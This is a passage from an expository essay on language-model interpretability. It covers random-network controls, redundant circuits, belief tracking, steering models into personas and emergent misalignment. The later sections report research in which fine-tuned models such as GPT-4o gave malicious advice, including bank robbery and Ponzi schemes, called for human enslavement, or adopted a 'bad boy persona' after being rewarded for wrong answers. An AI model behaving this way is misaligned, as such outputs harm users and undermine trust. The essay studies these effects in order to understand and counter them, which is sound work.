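Untrained networks are a useful check on other methods too, much as a dead salmon was for brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put the salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will look significant by chance.

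*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Sparse autoencoders have found interpretable-looking features in transformers with random weights, and probes and circuit searches have produced plausible findings there too. The paper proposes a simple test, which is to run the same method on many randomized copies of the network. If $k$ of $B$ copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

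$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 random copies, none of which does as well, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but at none were they significantly better than the same probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the real model gave significantly better results than the copies. In a Pythia model, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude from the vectors for their names, before any layer had processed them. Random layers lowered this figure to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random networks.

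BERT may still represent sentiment despite these results. A probe can detect sentiment in a random network because the review contains words such as "dreadful", and enough of that information survives the random layers. Likewise, a probe might detect a toxic mixture in a network that had learned no chemistry, because the words "bleach" and "ammonia" are enough. The relevant quantity is how much better a probe does on the trained network than on a random one.

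The choice of random network determines what the comparison tests. Randomizing every weight tests whether training contributed to the match. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing the layers tests whether the trained layers contributed, and a partly trained copy can show when they began to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many such controls require very few resources, such as shuffling the labels or randomizing only one block of layers.

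### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation of a network can pass all these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests. One algorithm could also match different parts of the same network.

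Researchers sometimes reach different explanations because the network does the same thing in more than one way. Suppose one part of Claude, A, responds to danger, another part, B, responds to the words "bleach" and "ammonia" appearing together, and Claude refuses if either is active. A researcher who removes B will still see Claude refuse and may report that it refuses because of the danger. Another who removes A instead will see the same refusal and may report that it is a reflex triggered by the words.

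*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the simplest case of this structure. A and B both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all reproduce the output. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't help, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple. But if $X$ is 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, while "B alone" predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves only "A and B".

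Better interventions can therefore rule out some explanations. In a large network, though, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal them. Redundancy also complicates the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. In the example, removing either A or B alone would not change the refusal, because the other would still produce it. Finding no change after removing A would wrongly suggest that Claude's grasp of the danger played no part. Ghosh's result about truth directions is open to the same doubt, as he recognizes.

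*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view, treating an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions about a network and scoring it by its average error on them. Interchange intervention accuracy, for example, is 1 minus the average error when the questions are all swaps and each wrong answer counts as 1. Once researchers have chosen the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error, which explanation is best is a matter of fact. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of them. Researchers who think that each network runs one particular algorithm, and that their job is to find it, have to do this too, because they need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

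### Whether features are things

Some critics object to the whole practice of finding and naming features. In *Reify This* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht accuse interpretability researchers of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. They compare sparse autoencoders with factor analysis, the statistical method behind the idea of general intelligence. Early psychologists found that scores on different mental tests were correlated, summarized the correlations with a single number, $g$, and then said that $g$ caused the scores. As Stephen Jay Gould pointed out, factor analysis will produce such a summary from any data, even a table of oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers.

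Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht add that language models now do the labelling, often badly. In one set of experiments, the label for a passage about Homer taking readers on an epic journey was "numeric values and related words". They regard Anthropic's most famous feature, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, as a cherry-picked success among millions.

But the bridge feature is also the best reply to them. Anthropic's researchers went beyond correlation by holding the feature at a fixed value while Claude was running. When they asked Claude what it was, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Spearman could not raise someone's $g$ and watch their test scores go up. Increasing a factor extracted from oak trees and cat whiskers, if anyone could do it, would presumably do nothing to a boat. If changing a pattern changes the output in a predictable way, the pattern is more than a summary of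 data, even if it is spread across thousands of numbers.

This reply applies only to features that researchers have tested, and only to what the tests showed. The bridge experiment shows that the direction makes Claude write about the bridge. It doesn't show that Claude normally uses the direction to think about the bridge, since a parasite feature could pass a similar test. It also didn't test the other features in the dictionary. The charge of reification is fair when someone concludes from a label alone that the model has the concept, but it is much weaker when researchers have used the label to correctly predict the results of swaps that could have turned out differently.

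### Controls for a claimed match

The table applies these controls to the claim that a certain state is Claude's belief that the mixture is dangerous.

| Control | In the bleach case | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the algorithm and the expected result of each swap before searching | The bleach state should stop the soap advertisement, and the soap state should permit the bleach one | Fitting a story to whatever turns up |
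| Compare the accuracy with that of a state that does nothing | Swap unrelated directions of the same size | High scores on easy cases |
| Repeat the whole search on random or partly trained networks | Use the same prompts and the same kind of map, on at least 20 copies | Information that was already in the words, or answers supplied by the map |
| Try the simplest maps first, and report how accuracy rises with complexity | Try single neurons, then rotations, then flexible maps | A map that does the algorithm's work |
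| Hold out whole kinds of input | Test other toxic gases, other languages and chemical formulas | Memorized examples |
| Check that the part of the state that detects the danger also affects the output | Change only what normally differs between dangerous and safe requests | Parasite features |
| Put rival explanations through the same tests, and report all that pass | Include "it reacts to the two words together" | Presenting one of several explanations as the only one |
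| Remove or force suspected backup routes together as well as separately | Remove the danger state and the two-word reflex at once | Missing a cause because another one covers for it |
| Repeat the search with new samples of prompts and new random starts | Report the range of accuracies and whether the same state turns up | A result that depends on one lucky run |

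## Linking the interpretation to the training loss

Comparing a trained network with copies that have random weights can show that training helped to produce a state that tracks danger. The comparison doesn't explain why training would do that, since the pre-training loss has no term for danger. Many people think training couldn't produce such a state. They argue that a model trained to predict the next token does only that, so talk of its beliefs describes the reader's impression rather than the model.

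Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, find a clear statement of the premise in Murray Shanahan, who calls it "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". Shanahan adds that prediction is enough to solve new reasoning problems, so he isn't using the fact to belittle the models. Those who do belittle them say that the models only predict, and the word "only" needs its own argument because two descriptions of the same act can both be true, as when someone signing a cheque both moves a pen across paper and pays a bill.

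### Wallpaper cleaner and genes

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's first argument is based on the idea that a thing gets a new function when people redesign it for a new use. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but the company doesn't seem to have changed the formula for that use, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that its function is still only to displace water. Chat models are like Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

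This argument works only for models that have had post-training. A model that has only been pre-trained can translate a sentence if prompted well, but by the WD-40 standard it would still be just a next-token predictor. The argument is also about what a thing is for, from which we can infer little about what happens inside it. For example, a telephone line that plays recorded jokes has the function of telling jokes, but nobody thinks the recording believes anything.

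In their second argument, Grzankowski and colleagues compare "just next-token prediction" to the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which natural selection acts only on genes. Some genetic elements spread by making extra copies of themselves even when this disrupts the rest of the genome. To understand that conflict, biologists have to consider selection on whole genomes too. They think the slogan is similarly mistaken because it treats the process that assembles a text as a full explanation of the text. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why only the first can tell you who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s.

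A defender of the slogan can easily reply that the first model learned to predict text about baseball. The analogy is also loose. Grzankowski and colleagues support it with a formal resemblance between evolution and reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a response and strengthens it if it succeeds. Pre-training doesn't work by trial and reward, so the resemblance applies to only part of how chat models learn.

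There is a more direct reply, which accepts that the model predicts tokens and asks what good prediction requires.

### Two authors

Suppose that two authors wrote equal numbers of the training texts. Each text is a series of "yes" and "no", with nothing to identify its author. The first author writes "yes" with probability 0.9 each time, and the second with probability 0.2. A new text begins "yes, yes". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first author is writing is

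$$\frac{0.5\times0.9^2}{0.5\times0.9^2+0.5\times0.2^2}=\frac{0.81}{0.85}\approx0.953$$

and the probability that the next word is "yes" is

$$0.953\times0.9+0.047\times0.2\approx0.867$$

No other prediction gives a lower average loss. A predictor that ignored the author would use 0.55, the overall share of "yes", and its average loss at this point would be 0.90 bits instead of 0.57. A predictor that used only the last word couldn't reach the lowest loss either, because a text that begins "no, yes" has the same last word but its best prediction is 0.452. Reaching the lowest loss therefore requires predictions that depend on who is probably writing, although the formula for the loss has no term for the author.

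Real texts have many more hidden causes, including what their authors take to be true. If an author thinks that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, the best prediction of the next sentence depends on that mistake. Pre-training therefore favours tracking what authors believe, as well as the facts that affect what people write. That fits Ghosh's finding that truth probes followed the beliefs of a scholar in 1500. Current models pick up a lot about authors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that they can identify an author, human or AI, from a single text.

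But the example restricts only the network's predictions. A network could make the same predictions by counting each word and looking up the answer in a table, and a probe might not reveal the difference. If $q$ is the probability that the first author is writing, the probability of "yes" is $0.2+0.7q$, so a probe for $q$ would succeed on any network whose activations contained the right probability for the next word. Evidence that a network has a belief about which author is writing has to come from cases where $q$ can't be calculated from the next-word probabilities.

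### Looking for the hidden source

Xie, Liang and colleagues worked out the Bayesian explanation of in-context learning mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their example, a model given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" can recognize the pattern of short biographies and continue with "Polish". They proved that, for an artificial family of texts, such predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes a model that fits its training text perfectly, so it applies to an ideal predictor and doesn't show what is inside a real network.

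Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on strings from artificial sources with hidden states. They then searched the activations for the belief state, which is the probability that an ideal observer would give to each hidden state. One illustration shows that two observers can make the same prediction about the next token while holding different beliefs about the source's hidden state. The source repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle and sees "01" knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. Someone who sees "10" should also consider the next digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, but should give a probability of 0.75 to a 1 after that.

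One of the sources they trained on has many such cases. It produces two random binary digits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. An ideal observer of it can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the belief states in the activations. The distances between them there closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states ($R^2=0.95$), but not those between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). So the network kept distinctions that made no difference to its immediate prediction. The belief states were spread over several layers, so a search of any single layer would have missed them.

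This is strong evidence that the information is present. It is weaker evidence that the network meets the use condition on beliefs, because Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses these states to update its predictions. Their sources also had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a source in text closer to English. A language model wrote 400,000 short texts while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The steering switched to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A small transformer trained only on these texts learned to track the hidden direction. A linear probe identified the direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the texts were made.

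A control transformer learned from texts in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving round the ring. It still reached about 52% on the ring texts, so most of the first transformer's success came from recognizing the traces that each direction leaves in the writing. The first transformer's remaining advantage over the control disappeared in the part of each text before the first change of direction, where knowledge of the ring couldn't help, as we would expect if it had learned how its source changes.

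An ordinary pre-trained model does something similar with numbers. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and after about 100 numbers the model's predictions roughly matched that distribution. They then switched the average from 300 to 700. The average of the model's predictions soon followed, but the predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle. The activations for different averages lay along a curve. Steering the activations in a straight line from 300 towards 700 made the predictions much too spread out at the halfway point, while steering along the curve largely avoided this. The model has a state that tracks the average, but it would be a mistake here to look for a single direction that represents the model's belief about it.

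Some evidence also comes from ordinary prose. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model after each sentence of a story how happy or sad the story was. Linear probes predicted the ratings from activations recorded before the question, and steering changed the ratings. This partly meets the use condition, though a rating of a story's mood is a modest kind of belief.

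### From one token to a whole passage

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved that training a recurrent network to predict one token at a time can produce coherent passages. Recurrent networks are an older design that carries information forward in a limited working memory.

Their proof uses a checker, a small network that reads the text so far and the next $k$ tokens and tries to tell the model's writing from the training text. It might look for mistakes in a calculation, for example. Suppose it flags the model's passages more often than real ones by an average of $a$. We can then adjust the model to make flagged passages less likely, and Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss per token by at least

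$$\frac{a^2}{4k}$$

If a model has nearly the lowest loss that a network of about its size can reach, no such checker can exist. Training doesn't require anyone to know what the checker would have looked for.

The formula also shows that a visible fault may raise the loss only slightly. If a checker of 10-token passages flags the model's writing 10 percentage points more often than real text, the guaranteed improvement in loss is only $0.01/40=0.00025$ per token, using natural logarithms. Two models with almost the same loss could therefore differ in ways that a reader would notice.

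The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss for a given size of network, which nobody can guarantee in practice. It also allows the network's running time to grow exponentially with the length of the passage. This matters for a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". An author can easily write such a sentence by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A predictor is given only the product and has to factor it, and no fast method is known for very large numbers. The theorem is also about resemblance to the training text, so a model that satisfied every checker would repeat the mistakes in that text as often as they occur there.

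### What the loss leaves open

Networks can achieve the same low loss in different ways. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It perfectly predicts the source with two random digits, but it lacks the linear arrangement of belief states that they found in trained networks. Something about training besides the loss must therefore favour that arrangement.

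Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, identified one such preference. They trained transformers on five independent hidden processes at once. A single joint belief about all five needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 10 in total. The transformers settled on about 10, even when they had room for the joint belief. In another experiment, the processes depended on one another, so separate beliefs made the predictions worse. The transformers still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions only gradually. Xie and colleagues had found a different gap between loss and learning. Their larger models learned better from examples in a prompt than smaller models with the same pre-training loss.

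Real models also fall short of the best prediction. One test is that a Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it will have after the next observation. In the two-author example, another "yes" would raise the probability from 0.867 to 0.892, and a "no" would lower it to 0.702:

$$0.867\times0.892+0.133\times0.702\approx0.867$$

*AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this requirement, so their learning from a prompt is at best roughly Bayesian. Li and colleagues also found that models weighted the same coin tosses differently in a list than in a summary, which supports this conclusion.

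Some of these shortcomings, like GPT-4's trouble with counting 29 letters, are predictable from the training objective. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found the same advantage for likely answers in several tasks that have a fixed procedure. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

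How common the task was also made a difference. GPT-4 perfectly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. The 13-place shift is over 100 times more common on the internet than the 12-place shift. When the same sentence was shifted 12 places, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." An ideal predictor wouldn't make this error, because a correct decoding usually follows such a request. GPT-4 seems to have been unable to carry out the procedure reliably and to have filled in words that are likely in English.

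*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, until McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% against 100%), but used far more reasoning tokens.

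Current models are much more capable than o1, so those percentages are of little use for predicting how they would do. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts that spelled out a strategy helped most with the less common shifts, but it tested older models such as GPT-4o. Anyone who repeats the tests should count reasoning tokens as well as errors, because the effect can persist after the errors have gone.

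Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the argument from two authors, because it replaces the prediction loss with a reward. Suppose a network earns one point for guessing the third word correctly. After "yes, yes" it should answer "yes" every time, rather than 87% of the time. It still has to track the author to some extent, since after "yes, no" the better guess is "no". But its answers no longer show how confident it is, and it earns nothing for distinguishing a probability of 0.87 from one of 0.6. If the reward depends on what users like, the facts affect it only as far as users can recognize them.

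### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

The reasoning about authors could extend to chat models if post-training worked in the same way. Marks and colleagues discuss a view they call "fine-tuning = conditioning", which treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. If $h$ is a hypothesis about that character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the response in the training example, then

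$$P(h\mid x,y)\propto P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h\mid x)$$

Training a model on a refusal to advertise bleach mixed with ammonia would make careful characters more likely. Careful characters also refuse to recommend bleach mixed with acid, so the model should refuse that too, even though no training example mentioned it.

The best evidence for this view is that training on the same response can have different effects depending on the prompt. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This doesn't happen when the prompts in the training examples ask for insecure code. Code written on request is evidence that the model follows instructions, not that it is malicious. Marks and colleagues also point out that the same persona vectors are involved whether a prompt or further training brings out a trait, as we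 would expect if both were evidence.

Taken literally, though, the view is false. Conditioning only redistributes probability among existing hypotheses. After a thousand more "yes"es, the two-author predictor's probability for another one approaches 0.9 and goes no higher, while training a network on those words would push the probability towards 1. A second pass through the same data also changes a network's weights again, even though it gives a Bayesian no new evidence. A real model may have countless hypotheses, including a character who always says "yes", which would explain the rise towards 1. But if there is a suitable character for every possible result, the view no longer predicts anything.

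Marks and colleagues themselves think the view is somewhat too strong, and the coin-flip test is evidence against it. They also cite studies that found some features only in post-trained models, many of them related to refusals and other typical chat behaviour. In one study, though, the features found only in the post-trained model made up less than 1% of the total. Another study found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

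For one common kind of reinforcement learning, the comparison with conditioning can be made exact. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model's probabilities $p(y)$. If $r(y)$ is the reward for a response and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

which is Bayes' rule with $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. Suppose the earlier model refuses a request 20% of the time, and a refusal earns 1 point and compliance 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy refuses about 65% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it refuses more than 99.9% of the time. The "evidence" here is whatever the developers chose to reward, multiplied by a strength that they also chose, and it needn't match how likely any character would be to respond that way. Conditioning is therefore a reasonable guide to light fine-tuning towards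 a character that the pre-trained model could already write, and it becomes a worse one as developers train longer and harder on reward.

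## Two cases followed from behaviour to internal states and training

Most of the experiments so far test a single step, such as whether a belief predicts choices or whether a direction changes answers. Research on two behaviours covers several steps. In the first, a chat model takes on a persona from examples in its prompt, and in the second, a model's character changes broadly after narrow training.

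### A formula for changing persona

If a prompt contains enough examples of an assistant answering like a psychopath, a chat model will start answering that way too. Steering can have the same effect without any examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that both methods change one quantity, the model's degree of belief in the persona. If $p$ is that degree of belief, their formula is

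$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+am+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the multiple of the steering vector that researchers add. The number $b$ is the log prior odds before any examples or steering. The last term is the evidence from the examples.

By Bayes' rule, the log odds after some evidence are the log prior odds plus a term for the evidence. If every example supported the persona equally and independently, that term would grow in proportion to $N$. Bigelow and colleagues use a power of $N$ below one because earlier studies found that language models learn more slowly as prompts get longer. For the steering term, they assume that the network represents the persona along a direction that a simple probe could read. Adding that direction then changes the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, just as a different prior would.

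Some invented numbers show what this predicts. Suppose that the log prior odds are −5 and the evidence is $0.5N^{0.6}$. The persona becomes more likely than not once the evidence reaches 5:

$$0.5N^{0.6}=5,\qquad N=10^{1/0.6}\approx46$$

If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the examples have to supply only 3, and the switch comes at $6^{1/0.6}$, or about 20 examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the persona | With steering of +2 |
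|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 12% | 50% |
| 46 | 49% | 88% |
| 128 | 98.5% | 99.8% |

The same steering adds 4 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and 39 points with 46 examples. A test on short prompts could therefore make an intervention look harmless even though it would change the model's behaviour substantially in a longer conversation.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, defined by psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier answers in character. Like persona vectors, the steering vectors were differences between average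 activations.

They fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the average answers of Llama-3.1-8B, then predicted its answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. On average, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples the switch would take, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for models from the Qwen and Gemma families and for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

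### A bridge law or a good curve fit

The term $am$ looks like part of a bridge law because it converts a multiple of a vector into a change in degree of belief. The predicted switch points are also the kind of new result that Nagel wanted from a reduction.

However, Bigelow and colleagues have no measure of the belief apart from the answers. They assume that the probability that the model answers in character is its belief in the persona. Given that assumption, the formula is an ordinary logistic regression of the answers on steering strength and a power of the number of examples, which someone could fit without any concept of belief. In Nagel's terms, calling the fitted quantity a belief is so far a convention.

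The Bayesian interpretation explains why the two effects should add in log odds, which someone merely fitting a curve would have had to guess. It explains the exponent less well. A Bayesian might discount later examples because statements on one theme partly repeat each other. That discount should depend on how repetitive the examples are, but here it is set by fitting the curve to the data.

Yes-or-no answers are also weak evidence of which persona the model has adopted, or whether it has adopted one. A chat model normally rejects psychopathic statements, so a model that had only learned to reverse its usual answers would give the same answers as one that had adopted a psychopathic persona. The formula did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96, on a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial sentences. To tell a persona from a reversal,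 researchers would need to ask questions in a different form from the examples.

When steering is very strong, the formula fails and the answers approach an even split between "yes" and "no", however many examples the prompt contains. This needn't count against the formula, since very strong steering probably moves the activations out of the range in which the persona is a simple direction, and gas laws also fail at extreme pressures. It matters more that steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini, and that the formula fits averages over many questions better than individual answers. The formula may therefore describe a tendency across conversations rather than a belief the model holds in any one of them.

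Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) didn't test this formula, but in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* they show what further evidence would look like by giving four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker. It should act as Bayes' rule recommends, represent the beliefs that the rule prescribes, use those beliefs when it acts, and get from them to a choice in the right way.

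The model's task was to recommend one of three flights to a user, whose preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time it had to infer from earlier choices. The study compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its reasonable mistakes, and the other on the flights that users actually wanted.

The Bayes-trained version made the ideal recommendation 84% of the time and the other version 69%. Probes found the prescribed beliefs in the middle layers of both, but more accurately in the Bayes-trained version. Tsvilodub and colleagues then inserted activations that represented a particular preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. The Bayes-trained version scored 0.77 on this test. The other scored 0.52, close to chance, so the beliefs found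 in its layers hardly affected its recommendations. Even in the Bayes-trained version, changing one layer at one token had no effect, and the insertion had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens.

To test the last requirement, they read the beliefs with probes and calculated the best recommendation by formula. This raised the first version's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which suggests that it was already using its beliefs well. The second version gained 9 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-trained version meets the first two requirements and partly meets the other two.

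Before either kind of training, Gemma 2 9B met none of the four and did little better than guessing. Yet the persona formula fitted a Gemma 2 9B chat model with a correlation of 0.97. A Bayesian curve on one task is therefore poor evidence that a model generally handles uncertainty in a Bayesian way.

The experiments show that, in several models' average answers, examples and steering combine as the persona formula predicts. They don't identify a state that holds the current degree of belief, or explain how later layers use it. The link to training is inferred from the theory that pre-training teaches a network to work out what kind of text it is reading, and Bigelow and colleagues didn't vary the training to check it. The results give some support to realization in the table of reconciliations, because a direction fills part of a role that the formula specifies, but they don't yet rule out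 that the formula is a useful fiction.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

In emergent misalignment, the evidence for a change of character comes from the model's answers to questions that look nothing like the training examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for. The trained model still answered many questions normally, but it sometimes called for humans to be enslaved or gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code.

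*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had preregistered. The broad misalignment largely disappeared in their control, where the requests asked for the same flawed code for a security course.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same subjects had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree after training on incorrect advice,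 so the fine-tuning probably did not merely erase safety training.

They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number with no wording for the model to imitate, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

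*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In the four open-weight models studied by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice led to misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. These measurement problems wouldn't easily explain such a large difference.

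### The "toxic persona" feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They then steered the original model along each of the top 1,000 features and found ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

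The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responded to prompts meant to get around a model's rules by giving the model a character to play. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The rise in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

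Vetter and colleagues added a control that the original study needed, because any feature that became more active after fine-tuning might produce misaligned answers if steered strongly enough. In each of three models, they steered 50 random features from the same list, and these almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. Each feature's highest rate of such answers, averaged over the features in each model, was at most 0.2% for random features and 2% to 5% for those chosen by their labels. Most of the chosen features still had no effect, but a few had very large effects. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% from fine-tuning itself.

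In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. But the features that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. Even if adding a feature produces a behaviour, the model may use other features when it produces that behaviour unaided.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* has the most direct evidence on this point. It identifies a small set of directions, present before fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of bad training data have in common. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned on this data raised broad misalignment to as much as 45.4%. The first result is especially informative because training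 could have produced broad misalignment in some other way, but apparently didn't.

This evidence supports the label "toxic persona" much better than reading the texts that most activate the feature would alone, but it doesn't show that the persona is a single thing. Of the other nine features that Wang and colleagues identified, several concern sarcasm or satire. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with a satire feature did reduce its accuracy. Models trained on different bad data also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's overall pattern.

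### Why training produces a general change

Wang and colleagues offer what they call only a "plausible explanation", based on the training loss. The model learns many characters in pre-training, some of them malicious. Malicious characters are more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening them makes the training answers more probable and lowers the loss. These characters also behave badly elsewhere, so the misbehaviour spreads.

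Some evidence supports the first part. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. But the documents came from a public collection that only resembles the models' own training text. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did, at rates of up to 10%. Pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect. Both the content and its form therefore matter. Nobody has yet removed documents about villains from the pre-training data to test whether the features still appear.

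The second part has a gap. All the training examples are about code, so a model could lower the loss as much with a narrow solution, learning to write insecure code and changing nothing else, as with the general one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a follow-up study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that the general solution is much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. An efficient solution lowers the loss a lot for a small change in the weights, and a stable one keeps the loss low when the weights are slightly disturbed.

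A toy calculation shows how efficiency could decide the matter. Suppose that training has to raise the log odds of insecure code by 4. A change of size $g$ makes the model more like a malicious character in general and raises the log odds by $4g$. A change of size $n$ affects only code and raises them by $n$. The target is then

$$4g+n=4$$

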